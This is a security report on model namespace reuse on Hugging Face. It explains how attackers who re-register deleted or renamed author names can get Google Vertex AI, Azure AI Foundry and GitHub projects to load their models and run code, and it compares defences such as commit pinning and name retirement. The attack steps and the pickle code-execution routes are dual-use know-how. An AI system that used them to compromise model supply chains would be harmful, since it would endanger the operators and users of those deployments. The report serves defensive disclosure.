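# Model Namespace Reuse: Unit 42's 2025 Hugging Face Attack on Google and Microsoft Model Catalogs

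## How software fetches models by name, and the first warning in 2023

In September 2025 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that anyone could register the name of a deleted account on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. Software that fetched a model by name alone would then get whatever the new owner had uploaded. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, used this to run their own code on deployments made through Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services for building and running AI systems. The technique relies on ordinary features of the site, and another security company had described much of it two years earlier.

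### Model paths and default downloads

The Hugging Face Hub is a collection of Git repositories, as Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* explains. Git is version-control software, and a Git repository holds a set of files and the history of changes to them. Each saved state is called a commit and is identified by a commit hash, which is computed from the repository's exact contents and history at that moment. A model's repository usually contains its weights (the numbers the model learned in training), a configuration file describing its structure, and sometimes Python code.

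Software fetches a model by its model path, which has the form Author/ModelName. The author name belongs to a user or an organisation. If an organisation called AIOrg publishes a model called Translator_v1, the path is AIOrg/Translator_v1. Two accounts can't hold the same author name at once, but they can hold it at different times, so a model path leads to whichever account holds the name now.

Many programs load models through Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, with the single call `from_pretrained("Author/ModelName")`. When the call gives no version, the library works through these steps:

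1. It requests the configuration file at that path from `main`, the repository's default branch, and so gets the file from the newest commit.
2. It notes that commit's hash and looks in a local cache for files already saved from the same commit.
3. It downloads any weights that the cache lacks, choosing the safetensors format if the repository offers it.
4. It builds the model with random weights, then replaces them with the downloaded ones.

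A March 2026 answer on Hugging Face's forum, *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, traces the first two steps through the library's source code, and Hugging Face's *Loading models* documents the other two.

The hash in step 2 identifies the contents exactly, but it doesn't guard against a replaced model, because the library has just got the hash from the Hub and has no earlier one to compare it with. According to the forum answer, the hash is mainly used to find the right files in the cache. The cache doesn't keep a program on the version it first downloaded, either. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that when a file has changed and a program requests the latest version, the library downloads the new file and keeps the old one beside it. A computer that has run the genuine model for a year can therefore pick up a replacement the next time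 it loads the model.

Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* confirms that the newest version on the main branch is the default for downloads generally. This is convenient while the publisher stays the same, because users get corrections without changing their code. But no step in the download process checks that the path still belongs to the same account as it did at the last download.

### Why loading a model can run code

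A file of weights should only hold data, but some formats also let it run code. PyTorch, the most common framework for building these models, traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in tool for writing objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. The dangerous instructions, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, are those that import a function by name and the one that calls that function with arguments from the file. The file cannot define a new function, but it can import Python's `exec`, which runs any text it receives as a program.

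Hugging Face demonstrates this by taking a pickle file that contains a short message and adding a command to print a taunt. Loading the file prints the taunt and then returns the message intact. A poisoned model could likewise run the attacker's code, then load and work normally.

People have uploaded such files to the Hub. In *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, the software security company JFrog reports roughly 100 models with harmful payloads. One of them, from a user called baller423, opened a reverse shell, an outgoing connection from the victim's computer that lets an attacker run commands on it. JFrog suspected that the uploader was a researcher, partly because the connection led to an address on a South Korean research network.

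The Hub scans pickle files and highlights suspicious imports, but Hugging Face warns that the scan is not foolproof. JFrog found that users could still download models the Hub had marked unsafe, and that JFrog's own test model triggered no warning. In the same month that Unit 42 published its findings, Trail of Bits wrote in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that people downloading models still had "little to no protection" against malicious files.

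Custom Python files are the other route. Some models need code that Transformers does not include, so their publishers put it in the repository. The library runs that code only if the caller sets `trust_remote_code=True`. This is a real barrier for a model nobody has used before, but a much weaker one after a change of owner, because a program that needed the setting for the genuine model already has it switched on for that path.

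Hugging Face designed safetensors to remove the pickle problem. A safetensors file consists of a short text header and blocks of raw numbers, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading one cannot run arbitrary code. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* recounts that, after an outside audit by Trail of Bits, Hugging Face and two partner organisations moved towards making safetensors the default format. But `from_pretrained` prefers safetensors only when the repository has such a file, which is up to the repository's owner. An attacker who recreates somebody else's model path can therefore upload only a pickle file.

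A program that accepts only safetensors files can still load a harmful model. An attacker can retrain a model, or edit its weights, so that it gives bad answers. This affects the model's output but not the security of the computer running it. The altered file contains only numbers, so a scanner that looks for dangerous imports will find none.

Saraf and Balassiano give a hypothetical example in which an organisation called DentalAI publishes toothfAIry, a model that finds cavities in dental images, and medical software comes to depend on it. A malicious replacement could produce wrong diagnoses or give the attacker lasting access to the systems that run it. Malicious code may be detectable in the file or through an unexpected network connection, but altered weights can be detected only by testing the model's answers on the right cases. Unit 42's demonstrations used code, so the wrong diagnoses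 remain hypothetical.

### Renaming and redirects

Owners rename or move models for legitimate reasons, such as a merger or a new brand. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* lets an owner rename a repository, transfer it to an organisation where the owner has sufficient rights, or move it between two such organisations. Each of these changes the model path, but the old path remains in other people's programs, notebooks and documentation.

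To keep those programs working, the Hub redirects requests from the old path to the new one. Saraf and Balassiano found that the redirect works on the website, in the programming interfaces and in the common software libraries. The Hub returns HTTP status code 307, "temporary redirect", and the software follows it automatically.

Redirects from old model names did not always work. An answer in the forum thread *How to change your username* describes a 2022 report about models whose author name had changed from KB to KBLab. The old path still worked in a browser and in Git, but `from_pretrained` failed. Developers merged a fix for the download library's handling of redirects that August. Such fixes keep programs working, but they also remove the error message that would have shown users that the model had moved.

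A redirect works only while nothing else uses the old path. In *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?*, a forum user, patrickramos, complained that an old link still led to a deleted repository after he or she had renamed the repository, deleted it and created a new one under the original name. The person who replied attributed the problem to the browser's cache and announced a change that should fix it permanently. So a new repository is meant to take precedence over an old redirect. The code-hosting site GitHub works the same way, and its *Renaming a repository* page warns owners that reusing the original name will break the redirect.

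This is sensible when an owner reuses their own old name, but it becomes dangerous when strangers can register that name. Suppose an organisation changes its author name from OldLab to NewLab, and requests for OldLab/Model now go to NewLab/Model. If a stranger registers OldLab and creates a repository called Model, the redirect stops, and the same line of code that fetched the genuine model now fetches the stranger's. The program doesn't fail during the switch, so its maintainers have no reason to look.

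### The AIJacking study

Legit Security, which sells tools for protecting software supply chains, published a study of this weakness in October 2023. It called the attack AIJacking, after RepoJacking, the name for the same trick on code-hosting sites. The study exists in two versions that differ on some important points. Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers “AI Jacking” Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023) reproduces the October text, and Legit Security's *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted* is a later revision.

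The researchers began by renaming one of their own accounts from "high-rep-account" to "new-high-rep-account", and saw that the Hub redirected requests to the new name. They then created another account and found that the old name was available. They also recorded a video in which they hijacked an existing model and inserted malicious code.

Real accounts in the same position were harder to find because the Hub offers no public archive of past names. The researchers instead used the Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages. They chose several dates and extracted the model names from each archived copy, adapting their code as the site's layout changed. Then they requested every model at its old path. If the Hub redirected a request to a different author name, they counted the account as vulnerable. They found "tens of accounts" this way.

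Legit Security suspected that the true number was much higher, since the archive had missed many pages. But the count may also include accounts that were safe from takeover. Hugging Face kept a list of names that nobody could register again, and a renamed account on that list would still redirect. The study does not describe any attempt to register each name it counted.

It does report one takeover of a prominent name. Legit Security claimed "sberbank-ai", the former name of the account "ai-forever", whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total.

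That figure shows how popular the models were, but it is a poor measure of how many people were at risk. One user can download a model many times, and the Hub keeps a repository's download count when its owner renames it. Only requests that still used the "sberbank-ai" path could have reached an attacker, and Legit Security gives no number for those. The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* attributed to the company's co-founder Liav Caspi the claim that the hack could quickly have corrupted hundreds of thousands of developers' apps, but neither version of the study supports a count of apps.

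Legit Security told Hugging Face about the problem and recommended name retirement, which means permanently barring anyone from registering a used name again. GitHub already did this in some form. Accounts of Hugging Face's reply differ slightly. According to the October text, Hugging Face "disagreed" and already protected popular names by adding them to a block list by hand. According to the revised text, it replied that it already had an internal mechanism for popular names. The Information reported, again from Caspi's team, that this mechanism automatically retired the old names of the most popular models and datasets, which left the rest to manual work.

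All three accounts come from Legit Security, which was promoting a product that detects AIJacking. Hugging Face declined to comment to The Information. The two versions of the study agree that Hugging Face added "sberbank-ai" to the block list by hand, and only after the report. If an automatic mechanism existed, it had missed this name despite its quarter of a million downloads. According to the revised version, Hugging Face did not respond further, and Legit Security did not know whether the mechanism had changed.

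Hugging Face therefore knew by late 2023 that a stranger could claim the old name of a renamed account, and that its protection had failed to cover a popular renamed account. This information was public, as was Hugging Face's official advice to request a specific version of a model. When Unit 42 published its finding in 2025, Garrett Calpouzos of the software security company Sonatype called it "repo-jacking by another name", according to Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*.

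This is a fair description of the renamed accounts that Legit Security studied, but the company's search could detect only names that still produced a redirect. When an author deletes an account along with its models, no redirect remains, so the search missed those names. The study also covered only developers who fetch models from the Hub themselves, not the cloud providers that had built the Hub's model paths into their own catalogs.

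## What Unit 42 demonstrated in 2025

Saraf and Balassiano published their study on 3 September 2025. They described an attack they called model namespace reuse, in which someone registers an abandoned author name and recreates a model path under it, so that old references fetch the new owner's files. They carried out the attack on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, then searched GitHub and Kaggle for more vulnerable models.

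### Deleted authors and transferred models

The study illustrates the attack with an invented organisation, DentalAI, and its cavity-finding model, toothfAIry. In the first scenario, DentalAI's developers delete the organisation from the Hub, which also removes its models. A program that requests DentalAI/toothfAIry then gets an HTTP 404 ("not found") error. An attacker notices that the name is free, registers it and uploads a harmful model called toothfAIry. The path works again, and every program that still contains it downloads the attacker's files.

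Users get a warning here because their software fails for a while. A clinic whose diagnostic tool stopped working would probably look for the cause and switch to another model. The surviving references are therefore likely to be in code that nobody was running at the time, such as an old notebook or a rarely used option. But if the path starts working again a week later, users could easily mistake the takeover for the end of an outage.

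In the second version, a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI. DentalAI transfers its models to the new owner, so toothfAIry moves to Dentalligence/toothfAIry and the Hub redirects requests from the old path with status code 307. DentalAI's administrators then delete the unused organisation. This frees the name, but the redirect keeps working. When an attacker registers DentalAI and creates a new toothfAIry there, the redirect stops and the old path leads to the malicious model. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* notes that this version may draw less suspicion because users never see a failed request.

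The administrators created the opening when they deleted the old DentalAI account after the merger, which freed the name for someone else to register. The transfer alone would not have exposed anyone, since the name was unavailable while the account existed.

| | Author deleted | Model transferred, then author deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the old path before the takeover | 404, not found | 307, redirect to the new path |
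| What users notice before the takeover | Their software fails | Nothing |
| Signs that the path is open to takeover | The author's page is gone | The redirect leads to a different author, and the old author's page is gone |

Attackers can look for the signs in the last row as easily as defenders can. The signs disappear once an attack succeeds, because the author exists again and the path returns a model normally, so checking for them only works before an attack.

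### Google Vertex AI

Vertex AI includes a model catalog called Model Garden, from which customers can deploy a model in a few steps. Deployment creates an endpoint, a cloud service that uses the model to answer requests and has its own machine or container and its own permissions. Some models come from Google and other companies, and many come from the Hub. At the time of the study, a green check mark beside a Hub model meant Google had verified that customers could deploy it on Vertex AI.

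The researchers checked whether the author of each Hub model offered on Vertex AI still had an account. They found "several" orphaned models, which Google still listed and marked as verified although the owner had deleted the organisation. In the example they show, the model was ready to deploy on Vertex AI while the author's page on the Hub returned a 404 error.

The researchers then registered one of the missing author names and created a model under it with the original model's name. They included code that would connect the machine running the model to their own servers and let them send it commands. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the connection opened and gave them access to the endpoint. They removed the harmful code from the repository after the test.

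The check mark indicated only that a model was compatible with Vertex AI. Google Cloud's *Use Hugging Face models* explains that a supported model has passed testing and can run on the platform, but that Google does not guarantee the absence of malicious code. It recommends that customers run their own security checks before using a model in production. For an orphaned model, the files Google had tested were no longer there. The mark was attached to the model path, so it carried over to the model of anyone who recreated that path.

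Google Cloud also describes a daily check of every listed repository with Hugging Face's malware scanner, and says it removes any flagged model from the gallery. This might catch a crude attack, but up to a day can pass between an upload and the next scan. The documentation gives no starting date for these scans, and Saraf and Balassiano don't mention whether any scanner reacted to their model, so their test doesn't show how well scanning would have worked.

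The researchers reached what they called "a dedicated container with a limited scope". A container is an isolated environment in which a program runs with its own files and settings. The researchers did not report breaking out of it, and they did not reach Google's internal systems or other customers' deployments. The access is still serious for the customer who owns the deployment, because code running beside a model can in principle read what people send to the model and change its answers. For instance, a bank that used the model to sort customers' letters could expose the letters.

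The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025, at least six months before they published the test. Any customer who deployed the same model while the harmful code was in place would have received the code too. Saraf and Balassiano do not say how long the code was there or whether anyone else deployed the model.

### Microsoft Azure AI Foundry

Azure AI Foundry's model catalog also includes many models from the Hub. The researchers picked out those models and checked whether each author's account still existed. They again found "several" orphaned models that customers could still deploy. They registered one of the available author names, uploaded a model containing the same kind of code as before, and deployed it. The code ran and gave them access to the endpoint.

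The attack was possible because a catalog entry for a Hub model was only a pointer to the model on the Hub. Microsoft's *Deploy models from HuggingFace hub to Azure Machine Learning online endpoints* explains that Azure did not store the weights of these models. Each endpoint downloaded them from the Hub when a customer deployed the model. *Microsoft and Hugging Face expand collaboration to accelerate Open-Source AI Innovation* (Sambasivam, 2025) is consistent with this account. In it, Sambasivam, a Microsoft manager, announced that the company would start hosting "certain model weights" on Azure so that customers could deploy those models without connecting to the Hub.

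A pointer of this kind would have been safe if it had included a commit hash, because a request for a particular commit of the original repository would not have returned the researchers' altered files. Their success implies that neither Google's catalog nor Microsoft's specified a commit for the models they tested. Microsoft's sample code does include version numbers, such as version 25 of the language model BERT, but these are the catalog's own numbers. A customer who specified one could easily have believed that it guaranteed the same files each time.

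The access on Azure came with the endpoint's permissions, and Unit 42 described it as "an initial access point into the user's Azure environment". How far an attacker could go from there depends on the customer. An endpoint that can only serve one model offers little, but one that can read a company's stored data offers a great deal. The researchers published a screenshot of commands that display the machine's name, the current user and the environment variables (settings that a system passes to its programs). They did not list the endpoint's permissions or report using them to reach anything else, so the test shows that an attacker could get into a customer's deployment on Azure but not that they could go further.

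How the code came to run on Azure is unclear. In May 2025 Hugging Face (2025) set out three conditions for models in the Azure collection:

- The model had passed security scans, including scans by tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog.
- Its weights were in the safetensors format.
- It needed no custom code from the repository.

Microsoft warns that deploying a model that requires custom code will fail with an error. If the endpoint had enforced the rules on file format and custom code when it loaded the model, it would have blocked both of the usual ways for a model to run code.

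There are at least two possible explanations. The Azure test, which the researchers don't date, may have taken place before these conditions applied. Or Hugging Face may have applied the conditions when it chose models for the collection, with no further check of the files at deployment. In that case, an attacker could take over a model's catalog listing with files that would not have met the conditions. Saraf and Balassiano don't name the file format or explain how their code started, so it is impossible to tell which explanation is right. Knowing this would help in judging whether the May 2025 rules would stop the same attack.

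The number of customers at risk is also hard to judge. From May 2025 the Azure collection held more than 10,000 Hub models, so "several" orphaned ones would be a very small share, but an attacker needs only one that people deploy. The researchers hid the names of the orphaned models on both services, which was sensible while others could still have claimed them. As a result, outsiders can't check whether those models were widely used or hardly used at all.

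### Open-source projects on GitHub

The researchers next searched GitHub for public code that calls the functions for downloading models directly from Hugging Face. They extracted the model names and checked whether each model's author had deleted their account, leaving the name open for registration. They found thousands of repositories that referenced models whose author names an attacker could register. Some were well-known projects with many GitHub stars, and some belonged to prominent organisations.

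Two examples, with the names hidden, show how such references get into a program. In one, the code loads a model by its path. In the other, the path is the default value of a command-line option, so anyone who runs the program without choosing a model gets the orphaned one, and may not know that the program downloads anything from that author.

The projects included both kinds of vulnerable path. If the original owner had deleted the model, the part of the program that loaded it should already have been failing. Programs that used a transferred model kept working, so their users had no reason to suspect anything. Saraf and Balassiano do not give separate numbers for the two groups, but the transferred models are more worrying because users are still downloading them through the old path.

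The "thousands" figure lacks a denominator, because the researchers do not report how many repositories they searched. They also do not report how many different orphaned models they found. That number could be small, since people copy code from tutorials and one orphaned model in a popular example could appear in hundreds of projects. The researchers do not say how many of the references would fetch a model in ordinary use. They also found reusable references in example notebooks, documentation and model cards (the description pages of models), and a path in a document does nothing until somebody copies it into a program.

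This part of the study was a search, and Unit 42 did not report taking over any of these paths or running code through any of these projects. Its article nevertheless opens by listing "thousands of open-source projects" among the places where attackers can run code remotely, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. A program that loads only safetensors files and does not allow custom code would still fetch the attacker's model, but it would block both of the usual ways for a model to run code. The search established that the references exist, and the two cloud tests make it plausible that an attacker could exploit many of them.

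Public code makes it easy to choose a target. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* notes that an attacker can pick a model name that many projects refer to, or one that a particular project uses. If the target is a particular project, the total number of vulnerable repositories hardly matters.

### Kaggle and the passing on of models

Kaggle is a Google-owned site where data scientists share datasets, notebooks and models. It offered thousands of models from the Hub, and the researchers found that "several" of these were open to takeover. They do not describe testing an attack on Kaggle.

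Unit 42 included Kaggle to show how one catalog can pass on another's problem. A developer might load a model through Google's own programming library, using the name from Google's catalog, so Hugging Face's name doesn't appear in that line of code. The developer may never have visited the Hub, and a security team that had blocked direct downloads from it could still believe the company was safe. If the catalog gets its files from an orphaned path, the attacker's model still reaches the developer.

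Whether this happens depends on when the catalog fetches the files. The Azure endpoints downloaded the weights again for each deployment, so a takeover would affect every later customer. A catalog that had copied the genuine model before its author left would keep serving that copy unless it updated the copy from the same path. Saraf and Balassiano don't explain which method Kaggle used. Their statement that the models posed "an immediate risk" to Kaggle's users is therefore less well supported than their findings on Vertex AI and Azure, where they saw the replacement model delivered.

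### What was new since 2023

The transfer route resembles the 2023 AIJacking attack, in which a stranger claimed a renamed account's old name and so broke the redirect. Unit 42 presents the flaw as its own discovery and does not mention this earlier work, though its 2025 study added a good deal to it.

Unit 42's research covered deleted authors, whom Legit Security's search for redirects could not detect. Saraf and Balassiano started instead from references in catalogs and code, and checked whether each author existed. This method finds names that something still depends on, but misses references in private code. In their GitHub search, they also checked whether the name was available to register.

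Legit Security counted "tens of accounts" whose names looked available, whereas Unit 42 counted thousands of projects that referred to such names. Many projects can refer to the same account, so the two counts don't show that the problem had grown.

The cloud demonstrations were the more important advance, since the 2023 study had tested no cloud catalog. The 2025 tests showed that a stranger could use a name abandoned on Hugging Face to run code inside a deployment on another company's service, under a listing that company had approved. They also cast doubt on the protection for popular names that Hugging Face had described in 2023. Google and Microsoft mostly filled their catalogs with popular Hub models, yet the researchers could register at least one author name from each catalog.

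Like Legit Security, Unit 42 had a commercial interest in its findings. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells cloud and AI security assessments, and the article advertises them at the beginning and end. This is more a reason to be cautious about its broader language, such as the claim of "a fundamental flaw in the AI supply chain", than to doubt its tests, particularly since Google began scanning for orphaned models after receiving the report. SecurityWeek and SC Media repeated the findings without testing them, so their coverage isn't independent confirmation.

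Saraf and Balassiano report no case of criminals using the technique, but their method was poorly suited to finding one. They searched for author names that nobody held, so they would have missed any name an attacker had already claimed, because it would have looked like any other active account.

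## How Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face responded

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025 and published its findings on 3 September. It had also told Microsoft and Hugging Face by then, but doesn't say when. The problem was only partly fixed at publication, and Unit 42 wrote that it was complex and that "its risk still exists". Its article describes a specific fix by Google but none by Microsoft or Hugging Face. SecurityWeek and SC Media also named only Google as having acted, and neither carried a statement from the other two companies.

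### Google's daily scan

Google now scans the Hugging Face Hub models on Vertex AI every day for orphaned models. The scan marks these "verification unsuccessful", and customers can no longer deploy them. It would have caught the orphaned models the researchers found.

The scan, as described, may have some gaps, though this is an inference and not a test result. One is the time between scans. If the scan runs at midnight and an author deletes an account an hour later, the model stays deployable for another 23 hours, and an attacker watching for deleted accounts could register the name within minutes.

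If the scan checks only whether the author exists, it will find an account with the right name and pass the attacker's model. An attacker who registers a deleted author's name before the next scan could therefore keep the listing indefinitely.

Transferred models could cause a different error. A scan that requested the old path and followed the redirect would reach the genuine model and report no problem, even if the old author name was available to register. The scan would have to check the old author name separately to detect the risk.

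Google could close these gaps by recording the commit hash of the version it tested and blocking any other version. But genuine updates also change the hash, so Google would have to test each new version before customers could use it. It would take less work to keep any model that fails a scan blocked until a person reviews it, but this would miss a takeover that began and ended between two scans.

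Saraf and Balassiano describe the scan in two sentences, which don't show whether it has any of these weaknesses. They also don't say whether the scan covers Kaggle, or what happens to endpoints that customers deployed before a model failed the check.

### Microsoft's stored copies

As of December 2026, Microsoft is not known to have commented publicly on Unit 42's findings. It has changed how its catalog gets models from the Hub, in a way that affects this attack.

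The hosting of some weights on Azure, which Microsoft had announced in May 2025, was under way by October, according to Hugging Face's *Microsoft Azure documentation*. A larger change followed in June 2026 with Microsoft's *Announcing Foundry Managed Compute* (2026), which introduced a new service for running open models on Microsoft Foundry, the later name of Azure AI Foundry. Hugging Face (2026) sets out how a model gets into the new service's catalog:

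1. The two companies choose popular models from the Hub.
2. They review each model's licence and look for custom code. They fix or exclude any model that would need to run other people's Python code when it loads.
3. Microsoft builds the software that will run the model and scans it for known flaws.
4. The weights come from the Hub once. Microsoft stores them on Azure after a check against the model card.
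5. The model goes into the catalog after tests of its speed and its responses.

Customers then deploy the stored copy, and Microsoft says these deployments need no connection to the Hub. If a stranger takes over the model path after step 4, customers still get the genuine weights. This protects customers better than Google's scan because it works even if nobody notices the takeover.

An attacker could still succeed by taking over the path before Microsoft downloads the model. Checking against the model card would not help much, because whoever controls the repository also writes the card. But the companies choose currently popular models, whose creators are less likely to have left the Hub. Hugging Face doesn't explain how Microsoft handles later updates to the weights. If Microsoft downloaded a model again after someone else had taken over its path, it would get the new owner's files.

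The new service also didn't immediately replace the old one. Microsoft described it as a public preview and gave it a separate registry (a list of deployable models). In a May 2026 copy of its documentation for the older registry, Microsoft still described endpoints that download weights from the Hub at deployment.

Gated models, which users can download only with the publisher's approval, worked in a similar way in January 2026. *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry* (vaidyas, 2026) explained that Hugging Face checks the customer's access token before the model downloads to the customer's endpoint. The token shows that the customer has the publisher's permission, but not that the publisher is still the same organisation. Someone who recreated the path would become the publisher and could approve every request or remove the approval requirement.

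Google and Microsoft advertise private networks and less work for customers as the advantages of stored copies, and neither presents the copies as a response to Unit 42. Microsoft announced part of its plan more than three months before Unit 42's article appeared, so it may have made the change for unrelated reasons.

### What Hugging Face has said about old names

Hugging Face has also made no known public statement about the findings, and no new rule on reusing names had become public by December 2026. The last public accounts of its policy, including the one in The Information, date from 2023 and don't specify how popular a name had to be for Hugging Face to protect it.

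Users were no better informed in 2026. In the forum thread *How to change your username*, a user wanted to rename an organisation from DZER-Studios to Vexion-LM. The most detailed answer came from someone outside the company, who had found no public documentation on whether Hugging Face keeps an old organisation name as a redirect or for how long. This person guessed that the Hub might reject some new names because it secretly keeps certain deleted ones. Another user had asked in June 2026 whether old model paths would keep working after such a change, and had received no official reply when that answer appeared.

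Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) has no entry from 28 May to 30 June about retiring names, though five weeks is too short to show much. A June entry describes a change that lets automated systems upload models without a stored access token, so attackers have no such token to steal. This doesn't help against model namespace reuse, because an attacker who registers an abandoned name has a valid account of their own.

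An organisation that plans to close its account can't tell from the public documentation whether a stranger could then claim its name. The safe course is to keep the old account open, even if it is empty.

### GitHub's retirement rule

GitHub's published rule, in *Renaming an organization*, lets anyone claim an organisation's old name after a name change. But GitHub permanently retires the combination of the old owner name and a repository name if the repository had more than 100 clones (full copies) or more than 100 uses through GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, in the week before the change. GitHub also retires the combination if the repository contains an action listed on its marketplace, and it protects the names of public container images with more than 5,000 downloads. GitHub's *Username reference* gives the same rule for personal accounts.

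Under a similar rule on the Hub, a stranger could register OldLab and publish new work there but could not create OldLab/Model, so programs that requested the old model would still reach its new address. The rule would very probably have covered models as popular as those of "sberbank-ai", the name Legit Security claimed in 2023, although downloads and clones are not quite the same measure.

The threshold would suit some models less well. A specialised medical model that three hospitals use might never reach 100 downloads in a week, yet replacing it could do more harm than replacing a popular toy model. GitHub also describes the rule for renamed accounts, but the orphaned models in Unit 42's cloud tests came from deleted accounts, so Hugging Face would need to apply its version to deletions as well.

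### The case for retiring every name

Hugging Face could avoid choosing a threshold by retiring every name that anyone had used. Popularity is a poor guide to danger because it doesn't show who depends on a model or for what. A rule without exceptions would also be easier for owners to understand.

It could, however, prevent rightful claimants from getting their names. Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used operating system, faced this problem in May 2025. In *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, Kastner (2025) asked whether a project member controlled the "debian" organisation that already existed on the Hub. At Hugging Face's request, Kastner created a temporary organisation called DebianOrg and looked for at least five people to join it. Hugging Face later transferred the original name to the project.

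If the earlier holder had deleted the account under a strict retirement rule, Debian could never have had the name. But the case shows that Hugging Face can examine a claim and make an exception. Such a transfer needs some care because it changes who owns a name, as an attack does. Any program that still requested a model from the earlier "debian" account would now depend on the new owner. Hugging Face could avoid this by transferring the author name but keeping the old model paths closed.

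Retiring names also allows hoarding. Someone could register hundreds of attractive names, upload a trivial model to each and delete the accounts, making those names permanently unavailable. A usage threshold makes this harder, but a short script can download a model 100 times. Retiring only full model paths limits the damage much more, because the author names remain available and the hoarder can block only the exact paths they created.

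Other code-hosting sites handle unused names differently. GitHub does not release inactive account names on request unless the request is a trademark complaint. GitLab's staff can free an inactive name for someone who requests it by adding "_idle" to the current holder's name. Under GitLab's *Name Squatting Policy*, a holder who wants to keep the name must say so, and logging in is not enough. The policy helps prevent hoarding, but it also lets new users take previously used names, which model namespace reuse depends on.

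Even GitHub's narrower rule sometimes blocks a legitimate owner. XuHandsome, in *After the acount username changed, The repository [name] has been retired*, described renaming one of their two accounts and giving its old name to the other. GitHub then stopped the second account from creating a repository called "kxs" because it had retired that combination of account and repository names. Staff could have reviewed the case and resolved it safely, since the same person controlled both accounts.

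Hugging Face could also hold a name for some months before releasing it. This would help with deleted models, since users would see their programs fail and have time to fix them. It would do little for transferred models, because their users' programs would not fail during that time.

The best option seems to be to retire every public model path when its author leaves or changes names, while leaving the author name open and letting staff make exceptions. This would have blocked both of Unit 42's cloud attacks, which depended on recreating an exact path. It would barely restrict newcomers, who could choose any other name for a model. Someone could still use a respected author's old name to promote new models, so Hugging Face would need to protect well-known author names separately.

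### Who can check what

| | What they can know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | When an account closes or changes its name, and who owned a path before | Refuse to let a different account recreate the path |
| The company that runs a catalog | Which models it lists, and which version it tested | Deliver only that version, from the Hub or from a stored copy |
| The customer | Which model paths appear in their own code and deployments | Check the author, request a fixed version or keep a private copy |

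Only Hugging Face can stop the attack for everyone at once, including people with forgotten old code. It has some of the data it would need to do so. According to the forum answer on renaming, the Hub's audit logs record organisation name changes as a separate type of event.

Google and Microsoft choose which models to list, so their customers can reasonably expect to receive the files that passed the tests. Responsibility is less clear for Azure's older registry, which Hugging Face creates and manages and which Microsoft says its support does not cover. Customers are meant to report Azure platform faults to Microsoft and Transformers library problems to Hugging Face. A listing whose model has changed owners is not clearly either kind of problem.

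Saraf and Balassiano argue that developers must also take precautions, and all three of their recommendations are for developers. This is fair for developers who write a model path in their own code, since they can see it and change it. Customers who pick a model from a catalog have less control, so the company that runs the catalog is better placed to protect them. After a takeover, looking up the author on the Hub no longer helps these customers, and they may be unable to see which commit the catalog requests.

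## What protects those who use models, and what later cases showed

Developers who write a model path into their code can protect themselves without waiting for Hugging Face or a cloud provider to act. Saraf and Balassiano recommended that developers request a fixed version of each model, keep a checked private copy, and search their code for names that an attacker could claim.

### Pinning a model to one commit

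Pinning means requesting a model at a fixed commit hash instead of its latest version. In Transformers, the developer passes the hash to `from_pretrained` as the `revision` argument.

Suppose a clinic's software has pinned DentalAI/toothfAIry to a specific commit, DentalAI deletes its account, and an attacker recreates the path. The clinic's request fails with an error because the new repository does not contain the old commit. The attacker can't give altered files the old hash, because Git computes the hash from the contents. Someone with a full copy of the original repository could upload its history unchanged and make the request work again, but the clinic would receive the genuine files.

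The setting also accepts the name of a branch or a tag (a label for a particular version), but an attacker can copy those names.

| Value of `revision` | What the program gets after an attacker recreates the path |
|---|---|
| None | The attacker's newest files |
| A branch name, such as `main` | The attacker's files |
| A tag, such as `v1.0.0` | The attacker's files, if the attacker has created a tag with that name |
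| The original commit hash | An error, or the genuine files if somebody has uploaded the original history |

For a transferred model, the error from a pinned request alerts maintainers to a switch that an unpinned program would make without warning.

A pin can't bring back a deleted model, so the clinic would still lose its diagnostic tool. Pinning also doesn't ensure that the version the developer first chose is safe, since anyone who copies the hash from the repository after a takeover pins the attacker's files. Pinned programs also miss corrections until somebody reviews the new version and changes the hash.

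Pinning a model version has benefits besides security. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) lists a missing model version among the coding habits that cause trouble later, because the model's behaviour can change without notice and nobody can reproduce earlier results. Its example fix replaces an OpenAI model's general name with a dated one. A dated name gives less protection than a commit hash, since the provider chooses the name and users have to trust that the model behind it stays the same.

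Software can also fail to apply a pin. OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes such a fault in vLLM, a program for running language models. Before version 0.22.0, vLLM could load some of a model's files from outside the pinned version. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48537 · Pypi · Vllm* (2026) gives the example of Kimi-Audio. vLLM loaded that model's main weights from the pinned commit but loaded an audio component's weights from the repository's default version.

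In that example, model namespace reuse would probably still have caused an error, because a recreated repository would not contain the pinned main weights. The danger was greater with GGUF, a format that holds a whole model in one file. When an operator named a GGUF file directly, vLLM ignored the pin for that file and could have loaded an attacker's replacement. The advisory does not claim that anyone exploited the flaw.

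### How rarely developers pin

In *Silent Injection*, Luke Hinds, founder of the software company Red Dot Rocket, and Fabian Kammel, an independent security researcher, measured how often developers pin models. Among the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub, they found 1,668 that used the Transformers library. They classed 1,618 of these as unsafe, 48 as partly safe and 2 as safe. Their headline figure of 99% misconfigured includes the partly safe repositories, and the unsafe ones alone make up 97%.

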